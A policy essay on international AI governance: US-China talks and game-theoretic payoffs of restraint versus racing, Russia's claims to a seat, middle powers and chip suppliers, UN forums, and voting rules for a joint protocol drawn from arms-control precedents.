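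In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that a pact between the two countries could work without trust. In Wagman's view, restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and the pact would provide that confidence through shared warning signs and brakes that the parties could enforce. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how developers build and release frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

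If verification is only partly reliable, the two countries can start with limits that they can check. Since either side might cheat, each has good reason to give up no more than it can confirm the other is giving up. But the risk of cheating is a poor reason to have no agreement, because without one China can race openly.

### Democracies first

Another objection is that talks could cause democracies to lose their lead. Anthropic's paper gives a detailed version of this view, and Amodei returned to it in an essay in June. Anthropic argues that the countries that build the most capable AI will shape the rules for it, and that elected governments should therefore build it first. It expects the Chinese Communist Party to use a lead for repression at home and military advantage abroad. It also fears that a close race would make companies rush their safety tests and make governments afraid to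 regulate.

Anthropic wants to give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls, acting against distillation and promoting American AI abroad. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks the talks will be most productive if the United States is far ahead. Amodei's September plan also combined chip controls with talks.

The point about safety is a good one, because a developer with an 18-month lead could spend a year on safety research and still be ahead. But it would have to choose to use its lead that way. If every Chinese developer closed tomorrow, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be racing one another. To turn a national lead into time for safety, the government would have to make all of them slow down, and the President has rejected that.

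A large lead may not make agreement easier. A country far behind has more reason to want a deal, but also more reason to reject one that would keep it behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to reach a mutual deal.

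Another article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest for a powerful military technology is. Both countries would get the technology at about the same time, which would preserve the balance of power.

The history of nuclear weapons gives this view some support. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union refused an American plan for international control that would have kept it from building its own. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. But this is only one case, and it is a poor model for AI because the two countries built thousands of warheads in the 26 years before they reached that agreement.

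Talking with China does not reduce the United States' lead. An agreement would reduce it only if American developers slowed down more than Chinese ones, and American negotiators could refuse such terms.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States has been building a group of AI partners without China. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). InternetUA, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join within a week.

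Pax Silica is an American initiative that by June included 24 countries as well as the European Union and Taiwan. In its declaration, members promise to identify the technologies and infrastructure that AI depends on, from chip-making knowledge to ports, and to protect them from theft and hostile control. They also plan five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and security. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports complaints that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

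The declaration's main commitments do not limit how fast developers may improve their models or require them to run safety tests. The declaration gives America's partners a role in protecting the supply chain but no say over what developers build with it.

It is also a poor example of putting democracies first, since it includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are hereditary monarchies. The United States evidently wanted partners with money, energy, technology or useful ports, and did not require them to be democracies. That may be sensible, but it makes it harder for the United States to argue that China's government is unfit for an agreement because it is unelected.

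*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a short article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacks the declaration and calls its signatories an "exclusive small circle". It argues that a few countries cannot define AI governance because it concerns all humanity, and predicts that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation. Beijing had made similar complaints about Amodei's September essay, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

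The newspaper is right that a few countries should not set the world's limits on catastrophic risk by themselves. That does not entitle China to American chips, since a country may generally choose whom it supplies with sensitive technology. China itself restricted exports in 2025 of rare earths, the metals that many high-tech products need.

### Restraint as a game

People who disagree about China's role often disagree about how much a country would gain by racing while its rival held back. A simple game with invented numbers shows why the size of that gain matters. The United States and China each choose whether to restrain their developers or race. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both restrain their developers, 15% if only one races and 20% if both race. A country that races alone also gains an advantage worth x, and the other loses x.

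Each country's expected result is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by its cost, adjusted for any advantage won or lost:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US −2, China −2 | US −15 − x, China −15 + x |
| **US races** | US −15 + x, China −15 − x | US −20, China −20 |

Suppose first that China restrains. The United States gets −2 if it also restrains and x − 15 if it races, so racing is better only if x is more than 13. Now suppose China races. The United States gets −15 − x if it restrains and −20 if it races, so restraint is better only if x is less than 5. China faces the same choices, which leaves three possibilities:

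| Advantage of racing alone | Each country's best choice | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| x below 5 | Restrain, whatever the other does | Both restrain |
| x between 5 and 13 | Do what the other does | Both restrain or both race, depending on what they expect |
| x above 13 | Race, whatever the other does | Both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint |

In the middle range, the game is a stag hunt like the one Landemore and Tang describe, and each country's best choice depends on p, the probability that the other will show restraint. Restraint is the better choice when p is greater than (x − 5)/8, which is 25% when x is 7, 50% when x is 9, and 75% when x is 11. A dialogue could do the most good in this range, because it might raise each government's confidence in the other's restraint without changing what either wants.

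When x is above 13, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does what is best for itself, and both end up with −20 when they could have had −2. Promises and better communication can't fix this, because each country would race even if it were certain that the other would not. An agreement would have to change the payoffs. For example, if a country that raced alone lost trade worth 10, racing alone would be the better choice only if x were above 23. Inspections could also help, because a country caught cheating within weeks would gain only a few weeks' advantage.

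Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In their game, restraint is always rational if x is below 5, and is rational between 5 and 13 if each state has enough confidence in the other. A January commentary in Fortune (2026) also places the two countries in the middle range, arguing that their competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

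People who expect a race are in effect assuming that x is above 13. An article in China-US Focus describes AI governance between the two countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which American policy puts national interests first, possibly harming everyone else's. President Trump's claim that the country leading in AI "wins" also suggests a high x. So does the fear that the loser would at best live under the winner's domination, which the Lawfare article describes and rejects.

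The prize essay *A Theory of International AI Coordination* argues that the payoffs determine which game two rivals are playing. Those payoffs depend on the risks as well as the size of the prize, and the thresholds of 5 and 13 come from the assumed risks. If every chance of catastrophe were a tenth as large, racing would always be best once x was above 1.3. Two people who agree on what victory is worth can therefore disagree about racing because one thinks it is much more dangerous.

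The countries may also value the advantage differently. If x is 9 for the United States and 15 for China, China will race. The United States will expect this and race too, although it would have held back if it had trusted China to do the same.

American chip controls could make an agreement with China easier or harder to reach. They reduce what China could gain by racing alone, which makes a deal safer for the United States. But they also increase what the United States could gain by racing alone, which gives China more reason to doubt American promises. Democracies-first policies could therefore help an agreement if the United States offered restraint in return, but could hinder one otherwise.

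### What the two governments agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the next day that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

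A near miss earlier in the year shows why such a channel could be useful. Huxiu recounts a CNN report of 18 September that an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst realised the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, and neither government has linked the episode to the new channel.

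The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar but more specific agreement in 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and lead to war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, said each country should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. Public statements did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

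Huxiu reports that China also insisted on reciprocity, because it did not want the United States alone to define which incidents were serious. That seems reasonable, since otherwise an American company might not have to report an incident that a Chinese company would have to disclose in full.

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The clearest public result that month came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military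 actions" (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

This is a broader promise than the one President Biden and Xi made in November 2024, that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the public account comes from Bessent, and the word "major" is vague. A country might decide that a drone attack on a single vehicle was not major, for example, so the Pentagon could keep this promise and still use AI in some of the ways that Anthropic refused to allow. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

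| Agreement | What it commits each country to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | Meeting to exchange views on risks and benefits | Whether the talks will produce any rules |
| Incident channel, September | Setting up a way to communicate about AI incidents | Which incidents to report, how soon, and what happens next |
| Shenzhen understanding, November | Keeping humans involved in military decisions, as Bessent describes it | What counts as a major action, and how anyone would check |

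These agreements give each country two of the weaker forms of a say in what the other does. The channel would provide information, at least after something had gone wrong, and the dialogue allows consultation. Neither country can vote on the other's models or stop a release. The agreements also provide no way to detect cheating, so they do little to solve the game if x is high, though they could still help if x is in the middle range. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the summit that the two leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

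Gilad Abiri, the critic of Anthropic's constitution, thinks the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece in the Chinese business publication Caixin, 2026). This fits Bessent's agenda and wouldn't require either country to give up its place in the race. Limits on the speed of training would be much harder to negotiate. They would probably involve access to chips, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said before the summit's results came out that chip export controls were not on the agenda.

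## Russia and the states that build no frontier models

The agreements that Trump and Xi made in 2026 left out about 190 other countries. Nearly all of these build no frontier models, so the US and China saw little need to consult them. Russia is a harder case because, although it is far behind in AI, it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, skilled state hackers and a veto in the UN Security Council. It is also fighting the largest war in Europe since 1945. Whether it should join the talks depends on what including a country is meant to achieve.

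### Russia's models and computers

Two companies do most of Russia's work on large models. Sber, a majority state-owned bank, makes GigaChat, and the search company Yandex makes the models behind its assistant, Alice. Other Russian companies start from Chinese models. T-Bank, for example, made its T-Pro models by further training Alibaba's Qwen in Russian.

Russia's main obstacle to building frontier models is a shortage of chips. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies banned exports of advanced chips to Russia, and Nvidia closed its Russian offices. Intermediaries in other countries still supply some, but the tens of thousands needed to train a frontier model are harder to hide than a few hundred.

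Yandex's Chervonenkis, the most powerful Russian machine in the public supercomputer rankings, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. Each can do about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in training. At that rate the machine would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the EU's strictest duties begin. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI put 100,000 newer chips, each about three times as fast, into one data centre. That data centre had roughly 200 times the computing power of Chervonenkis, and the leading developers have expanded a great deal since. Russia has other machines, some undisclosed, but they almost certainly don't close this gap.

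Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Russia can therefore download Chinese models and use AI that it could not have built.

### Russia's official positions

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Now that other countries lead, Russian officials mostly argue that nobody should dominate AI. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that generally accepted rules for AI are possible only if all countries take part as equals, according to the Russian news site Life.ru.

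Three days earlier, the deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, had given the Security Council more detail. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, reports that he wanted any dialogue on AI to include everyone, work by consensus and take place between states. He also said that each state decides for itself how to keep AI under human control, for instance by limiting where and for how long a system may operate. Repkin accused Western governments of holding private summits on military AI without most developing countries, and asked for the Global South to have fair access to the technology.

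Developing countries have good reason to want those last two things. But Russia's conditions would also suit a government that wants influence without supervision. Requiring consensus would let such a government block any rule, and national control would let it keep foreign inspectors out. Limiting talks to states would exclude outside evaluators and a citizens' assembly.

Russia takes a similar position in BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil. In July 2025 the group's leaders called for global AI governance centred on the UN. Putin had announced a network for joint AI research with BRICS partners in December 2024. The network might replace some of the foreign contacts Russian researchers have lost since 2022.

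Russian officials showed little sympathy for the calls for a slowdown. Kirill Dmitriev, who heads Russia's sovereign wealth fund and serves as an envoy for Putin, replied that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, according to the state news site Vesti. In October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that some countries were turning AI into a weapon and that Russia had to be ready (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper). Neither statement is formal policy. Dmitriev's is a little surprising, because a limit on training would bind the United States and China long before it bound Russia and would give Russia time to catch up, though he may have doubted that anyone would keep to it.

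In late November a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The Russian newspaper Kommersant lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The text leaves out military uses and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. According to Vesti, the sponsors say AI must not become a monopoly of chosen states or companies.

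Britain objected that the vote itself showed a lack of consensus, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That was a fair reply to a government that had told the Security Council in September that AI talks must work by consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, so not all 57 votes against the draft were objections to its content.

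### Four grounds for a seat

A country might claim a say in the rules because it can build frontier models, could wreck an agreement, would suffer if something went wrong, or would follow the rules.

Russia's ability to build frontier models gives it almost no claim to a say in the rules. China's consent matters because its developers could exceed a limit on training, but Russia's developers could not exceed any limit the leading countries are likely to set. Russia's signature would therefore add little today. It might add more if sanctions ended or someone found a much cheaper way to train models, so an agreement should at least let Russia join later.

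Russia has much more ability to wreck an agreement. It could steal a model that others had agreed to withhold, since a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can be copied like any other files. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian foreign intelligence had broken into its executives' email, and in March it said the intruders had also reached some of its source code. Russia could also shelter developers who wanted to escape limits elsewhere. Ransomware gangs have worked from Russia for years with little interference as long as they attacked foreigners. A large laboratory would find few chips there, but a small group modifying stolen or downloaded models would not need many.

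Russia can also veto Security Council resolutions. In March 2024 it blocked the renewal of a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, while the panel was looking into North Korean arms shipments to Russia. The panel closed the next month. If an AI agreement relied on the Security Council for inspections, a veto could end those too, though states can avoid this by setting up an inspectorate under their own treaty.

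Russia's ability to do damage is a reason to bargain with it, but does not entitle it to a say in the rules. If hacking earned a government a say, other governments would take up hacking to get one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 addressed a similar problem by limiting nuclear-power status to states that had tested a bomb before 1967, so that no state could gain the status by testing one later.

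Under the all-affected principle, Russians have the same moral claim to a say in the rules as everyone else, because frontier AI could harm them too. They may be more exposed than most to AI-assisted hacking, because many Western companies have stopped supporting the software that Russian hospitals and banks use. As in China, the claim belongs to the public, but the government that would make it for them has not faced a competitive election in many years.

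Russia's record of keeping rules is poor, but not uniformly so. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Russia and the United States carried out 328 inspections of each other's bases, and the United States judged for years that Russia was within the limits. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Russia's record on agreements is worse where outsiders could see less. International inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. The next year someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility. In 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders. It broke that promise in 2014 and 2022.

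The United States has also withdrawn from treaties, including the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but it gave notice first. Other governments can plan for an open withdrawal much more easily than for secret violations. They could therefore trust a Russian promise to limit AI only about as far as inspections could verify it, and Repkin's position on national control would rule out those inspections.

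### Nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine

The best argument for including Russia is its nuclear arsenal, not its AI industry. Russia has about 4,300 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile, slightly more than the United States. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. An AI system reading the same signals might do better or worse than Petrov, so people in every country have an interest in how Russia would use one.

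Russia's leaders may also fear a rival's AI. If they believed that an American model could find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, they might put their forces on higher alert or give commanders less time to think. Talks could make that less likely even if Russia never trained a competitive model.

The first argument against giving Russia a say is its war in Ukraine. Global Issues' *Lavrov issues call for new Eurasian ‘security architecture’* (2026) reports that Lavrov called for equality among states and, in the same speech, promised that Russia would carry the war "through to the end". A government that is trying to conquer its neighbour is a poor advocate for equal rights, and a prominent seat would help to end its isolation. Russia could also use shared safety research in its weapons. Finally, sanctions rule out offering it access to chips, the reward that might interest it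 most.

Rivals have negotiated during wars before. Richard Nixon signed the 1972 missile agreements in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnamese ports that Soviet ships were using. Both governments thought the danger of nuclear war was too great to wait for peace in Vietnam. This is a good precedent for talking to Russia about nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for talks on training limits, where Russia has much less to give up.

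### A part in some talks

Russia could therefore join talks on AI in nuclear command without joining those on training limits, but its voting record makes even this look doubtful. In 2024 a UN committee passed a resolution on military AI by 165 to 2, with only Russia and North Korea voting against (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). A similar text passed by 166 to 5 in November 2025. This time the United States switched sides and voted with Russia (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

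Both countries also opposed a resolution asking nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of the use of nuclear weapons. According to a United Nations record, the vote was 118 to 9, with France also against. But the United States had made nearly the same promise alongside China in 2024, and France and Britain had made it publicly in 2022. Nuclear powers evidently object more to the General Assembly supervising their arsenals than to the rule itself. American officials also asked Russia to make the promise in 2024, but it did not join China in doing so.

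In early September 2026 a group of government experts on autonomous weapons, with Russia taking part, agreed on a report by consensus in Geneva. RAPSI quotes Repkin as saying that the report contains a working definition of such weapons and ways to keep humans in control of them. This is some encouraging evidence that Russia will accept written limits when it has helped draft them and could have blocked them, though the report is not binding.

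Because a model trained in California could one day threaten Russian submarines, Moscow would be justified in raising that danger in the nuclear talks and asking for a warning when an incident might affect its systems. It might also object that AI rules and nuclear arms control can't be separated, but the danger would not justify giving Russia a vote on each training run when it trains no comparable models and admits no inspectors.

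### Middle powers and chip suppliers

Every country is exposed to a catastrophe, so exposure can't distinguish one claim from another. The other three grounds can.

| Country or group | Ability to build | Ability to wreck or support an agreement | Willingness to keep rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Low | High: theft, shelter, Security Council veto | Poor without inspection |
| European Union | Modest | High: large market, power to withdraw models | Good: has bound itself by law |
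| Britain | Strong researchers, little capital | Some: respected testers, Security Council veto | Good |
| India | Growing | Some: very large market and workforce | Wary of treaties that favour early leaders |
| Gulf states | Money and energy, but American chips | Some: could host developers who leave stricter countries | Largely untested |
| Makers of chips and chip-making machines | Varies | Very high: can cut off supply | Good on export controls so far |
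| Poorer states | Almost none | Low | Few chances to show it |

The countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment have the most underrated claim to a say. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Japan makes other essential equipment, South Korea makes much of the memory, and factories in Taiwan produce nearly all the leading AI chips. These suppliers could enforce a limit on training by refusing to sell to anyone who broke it, or undermine it by selling to them anyway. On practical grounds, the Netherlands, with 18 million people, has a better claim than Russia to a seat where training limits are decided. Taiwan's claim is just as strong, but it is not a UN member, and Beijing would resist giving it a seat in any other body.

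Talent alone has not given Britain a frontier developer of its own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American. Steinbock (2026), in *Global AI Race and Existential Risks*, puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $4.5 billion in Britain and $2.6 billion in France, against $286 billion in the United States. Steinbock argues that Amodei's plan for coordination is too centred on one country and that many powers should share in it. The investment gap helps explain why sharing it is hard. Middle powers could not replace American developers even as a group, so for now their influence comes from their markets, machines and laws.

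India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely because the treaty permanently allowed some states to have nuclear weapons and barred all others from having them. India would probably object to an AI agreement that let only the countries now leading in AI train the largest models. It would more easily accept a limit that applied to every country, including the leading ones.

The Gulf states have money and cheap energy. Saudi Arabia has announced a $100 billion AI programme, according to Steinbock, and the United Arab Emirates is building a huge data centre campus with OpenAI among its partners. A developer unhappy with American or European rules might be welcome there. But the chips require American export licences, so Washington could make compliance with an agreement a condition of supply.

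### Poorer states

Most poorer countries have only one of the four grounds, exposure to harm, but their exposure is often severe. According to EconoTimes, a Microsoft executive told the Security Council in November that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered software flaw into a working attack. A large bank in New York may be able to repair its systems in that time, but a district hospital in Kenya with perhaps one technician probably can't.

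These countries have had very little say. In 2024 a UN report counted the countries that took part in the seven most important international initiatives on AI. Only the rich democracies of the G7 belonged to all seven, and a hundred countries belonged to none, according to Chesterman, who worked on the report.

The General Assembly has since given every region a place in the scientific panel and in a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It created both together without a vote, according to the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA, 2025). The Dialogue, which is open to all UN members, first met in Geneva in July 2026. A government that belonged to no international AI governance initiative in 2024 can now speak there, but it still cannot vote on any rule that binds a developer.

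Zambia may not be able to send anyone to the second Dialogue. It abstained on Russia's resolution because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part. A few million dollars a year for travel, translation and technical staff would give Zambia more say than another resolution about equality.

Russia is courting these governments, but Western diplomats would be wrong to treat their votes as Russia's work. Although Cuba is an old ally of Moscow, its argument that developing countries need a role in making and governing AI would be just as sound if Norway made it. Mexico also voted for the text, while asking others to respect the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Many of the 79 presumably wanted access to AI at least as much as limits on it. A farmer who fears a dangerous model may also want a good one to diagnose a sick child, and the government has to represent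 both concerns.

### The forums compared

| Forum | Members | Powers | Output by December 2026 | US position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | Assess evidence | A brief on the OpenAI incident | Voted against the list of experts |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discuss | First session, July 2026 | Rejects international control of AI |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | Can bind every state | Debates, but no binding rules for AI | Opposes a pause, and has a veto |
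| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Issue voluntary declarations | Declarations, company promises, safety institutes | Signed in Britain in 2023, refused in Paris in 2025 |
| China's AI organisation | 29 countries | Meant to standardise AI rules | Announced in July 2026 | Not a member |

The United States allowed the scientific panel to be created in 2025 but voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach by the UN, although it can only publish assessments.

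The summits began with more American support. In 2023 Britain brought 28 countries, including the United States and China, to Bletchley Park, where they agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Several governments then founded safety institutes. Chesterman writes that by the Paris summit of February 2025 the hosts had replaced safety with "action", and that many attendees thought it was more of a trade show. The US and British governments declined to sign its declaration. India held the next summit in February 2026. A host can change the subject of the whole series and leave out any country it likes, which is roughly what Repkin complained about.

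China has tried to fill the gap. In July 2025 its premier proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and a year later, at the annual AI conference in Shanghai, Xi announced a body of 29 countries that will be based in the city. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (a magazine report of August 2026) says the heads of state of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand attended, and quotes an American scholar who thought Washington had "completely ceded the AI-governance agenda to China". That is an overstatement, since 29 countries are far from a majority and the largest developers are American. But if the new body copies China's own rules, its members could end up with common standards for labelling AI-generated images but not for dealing with loss of control over an AI agent.

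The UN's meetings in September 2026 showed how many governments now want more than this. Secretary-General António Guterres had already said that the leading AI countries needed common limits to avoid a global catastrophe, the Russian agency RIA Novosti reported. He then called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). France's foreign minister told the Security Council that AI capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control them. Sam Altman told the same meeting that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

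President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause, Xinhua reports. China called for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and safety, which commits it to very little. The 22 governments that signed the declaration can regulate what developers sell in their own countries, but without the United States and China they can't limit how fast anyone trains the next model.

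## How a joint protocol could divide the say

If the United States and China wanted such a limit, they would need a joint protocol, which is an agreement between states, including rivals, on how companies may develop frontier AI. The drafters would have to decide which states can join, how members vote, who inspects whom, and what part companies play. These choices are separate, so a country can be a member without voting on everything, and it can admit inspectors and still keep a veto.

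### Earlier agreements between rivals

The first plan to control nuclear weapons failed partly over the Security Council veto. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy. Its inspectors would have free access to every country, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

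The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first and keep its veto. It expected, with good reason, to lose most votes in a UN full of American allies. That December ten members of the commission voted for the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation. Stalin probably wanted a bomb whatever the rules were, so a better voting rule might not have saved the plan.

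Both countries did join the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Any UN member can join, but apart from the 12 founders, a treaty member can vote only while it does substantial research on the continent, such as by running a station. About half of the nearly 60 treaty members can vote. They decide by consensus, and each may send observers to any station at any time. Giving votes to the states that do the research made sense for harmless science, but for frontier AI it would reward states for building the models that the protocol should restrain and leave Kenya without a vote.

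The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a board of 35 member states. The outgoing board chooses 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all member states elects the other 22 by region. No member has a veto. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with the United States, Russia and China all in favor. Only the Council could then impose penalties, and its permanent members could veto them. Baruch had tried to remove the veto over punishment, but at the IAEA the great powers agreed only that none of them could veto a finding that a country had broken the rules.

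The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no voting body that could overrule either side. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other. American inspectors spent years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile, part of which looked much like part of a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray large loads as they left. They didn't need to see how the factory made its missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

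The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, comes closest to a vote by computing capacity. Originally, two-thirds of the members could tighten the limits for everyone if they accounted for at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled chemicals. Governments dropped the consumption test in 1990, when they were trying to bring in China and India. The new rule required support from two-thirds of the members voting, including majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. In practice, members have decided by consensus, but each group knows it can block a change.

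Frontier AI would be harder to control than any of these. Private companies build the models on chips that also serve hospitals and banks. Someone can steal a model by copying its weights onto a drive, which is impossible with a missile. No instrument can detect a training run from another continent the way seismometers detect nuclear tests. A country that gives up a more capable model may also have nothing as good to use instead, whereas chemical companies found substitutes for most of the substances that damaged the ozone layer.

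For these reasons, Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, prefers finance to nuclear arms control as a model. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering without a treaty. Its members, which include the United States and China, assess one another and publicly list countries that fall short. Banks then treat those countries with caution. The members suspended Russia in 2023 and continued without it. The model suits an industry of private companies, but it allows many failures. Some money laundering still happens every day, whereas a single secret training run might be enough to defeat a limit on frontier AI.

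### Who could pass or block a limit

Suppose all 193 UN members join the protocol and vote on a cap on the size of training runs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research organisation, puts 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves 18% for everyone else. If every state votes, four possible rules give these results:

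| Rule | Who can pass the cap | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Any 97 states | Any 97 states |
| Unanimity | All 193 together | Any one state |
| Three-quarters of capacity | The US, with states holding another 3% | The US alone, or China with states holding more than 15% |
| More than half of states and more than half of capacity | The US with any 96 others | The US alone, or any 97 states |

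If each state had one vote, 97 states that train no frontier models could pass a cap over the objections of the United States and China, which would probably ignore it. Requiring unanimity would avoid that problem, but it would let Nauru, with about 12,000 people, block a cap that every other state wanted.

The capacity rule gives the United States a veto but not China. The United States could find the missing 3% among its friends and pass a cap that China opposed. The two countries could also pass one together without the consent of the other 191 states. The double majority looks fairer because it also requires the consent of most states, but the United States would still decide the capacity test alone, since it has more than half the capacity. China's 10% would have no effect, leaving it with no more power over the result than Nauru. China would have much the same reason to refuse as the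 Soviet Union had in 1946.

American allies would also have little say if votes were allocated by computing capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips.

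The results also depend on how one measures capacity. China's share rises to about 18% if one counts chips regardless of how powerful they are, according to Yam News, a Taiwanese site. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gives China 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46%, though these figures apparently cover more than AI. Li (2026) reports in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* that Wu expects China's share to grow by nearly half by the end of the decade.

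On Wu's current figures, the United States would lose its veto under the double majority, because the other states would have 54% of the capacity. China, with 30%, could block a three-quarters vote alone. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States to have 80% by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). The United States could then pass any cap alone under the three-quarters rule. Negotiators would therefore argue as hard about how to measure capacity as about the voting rule.

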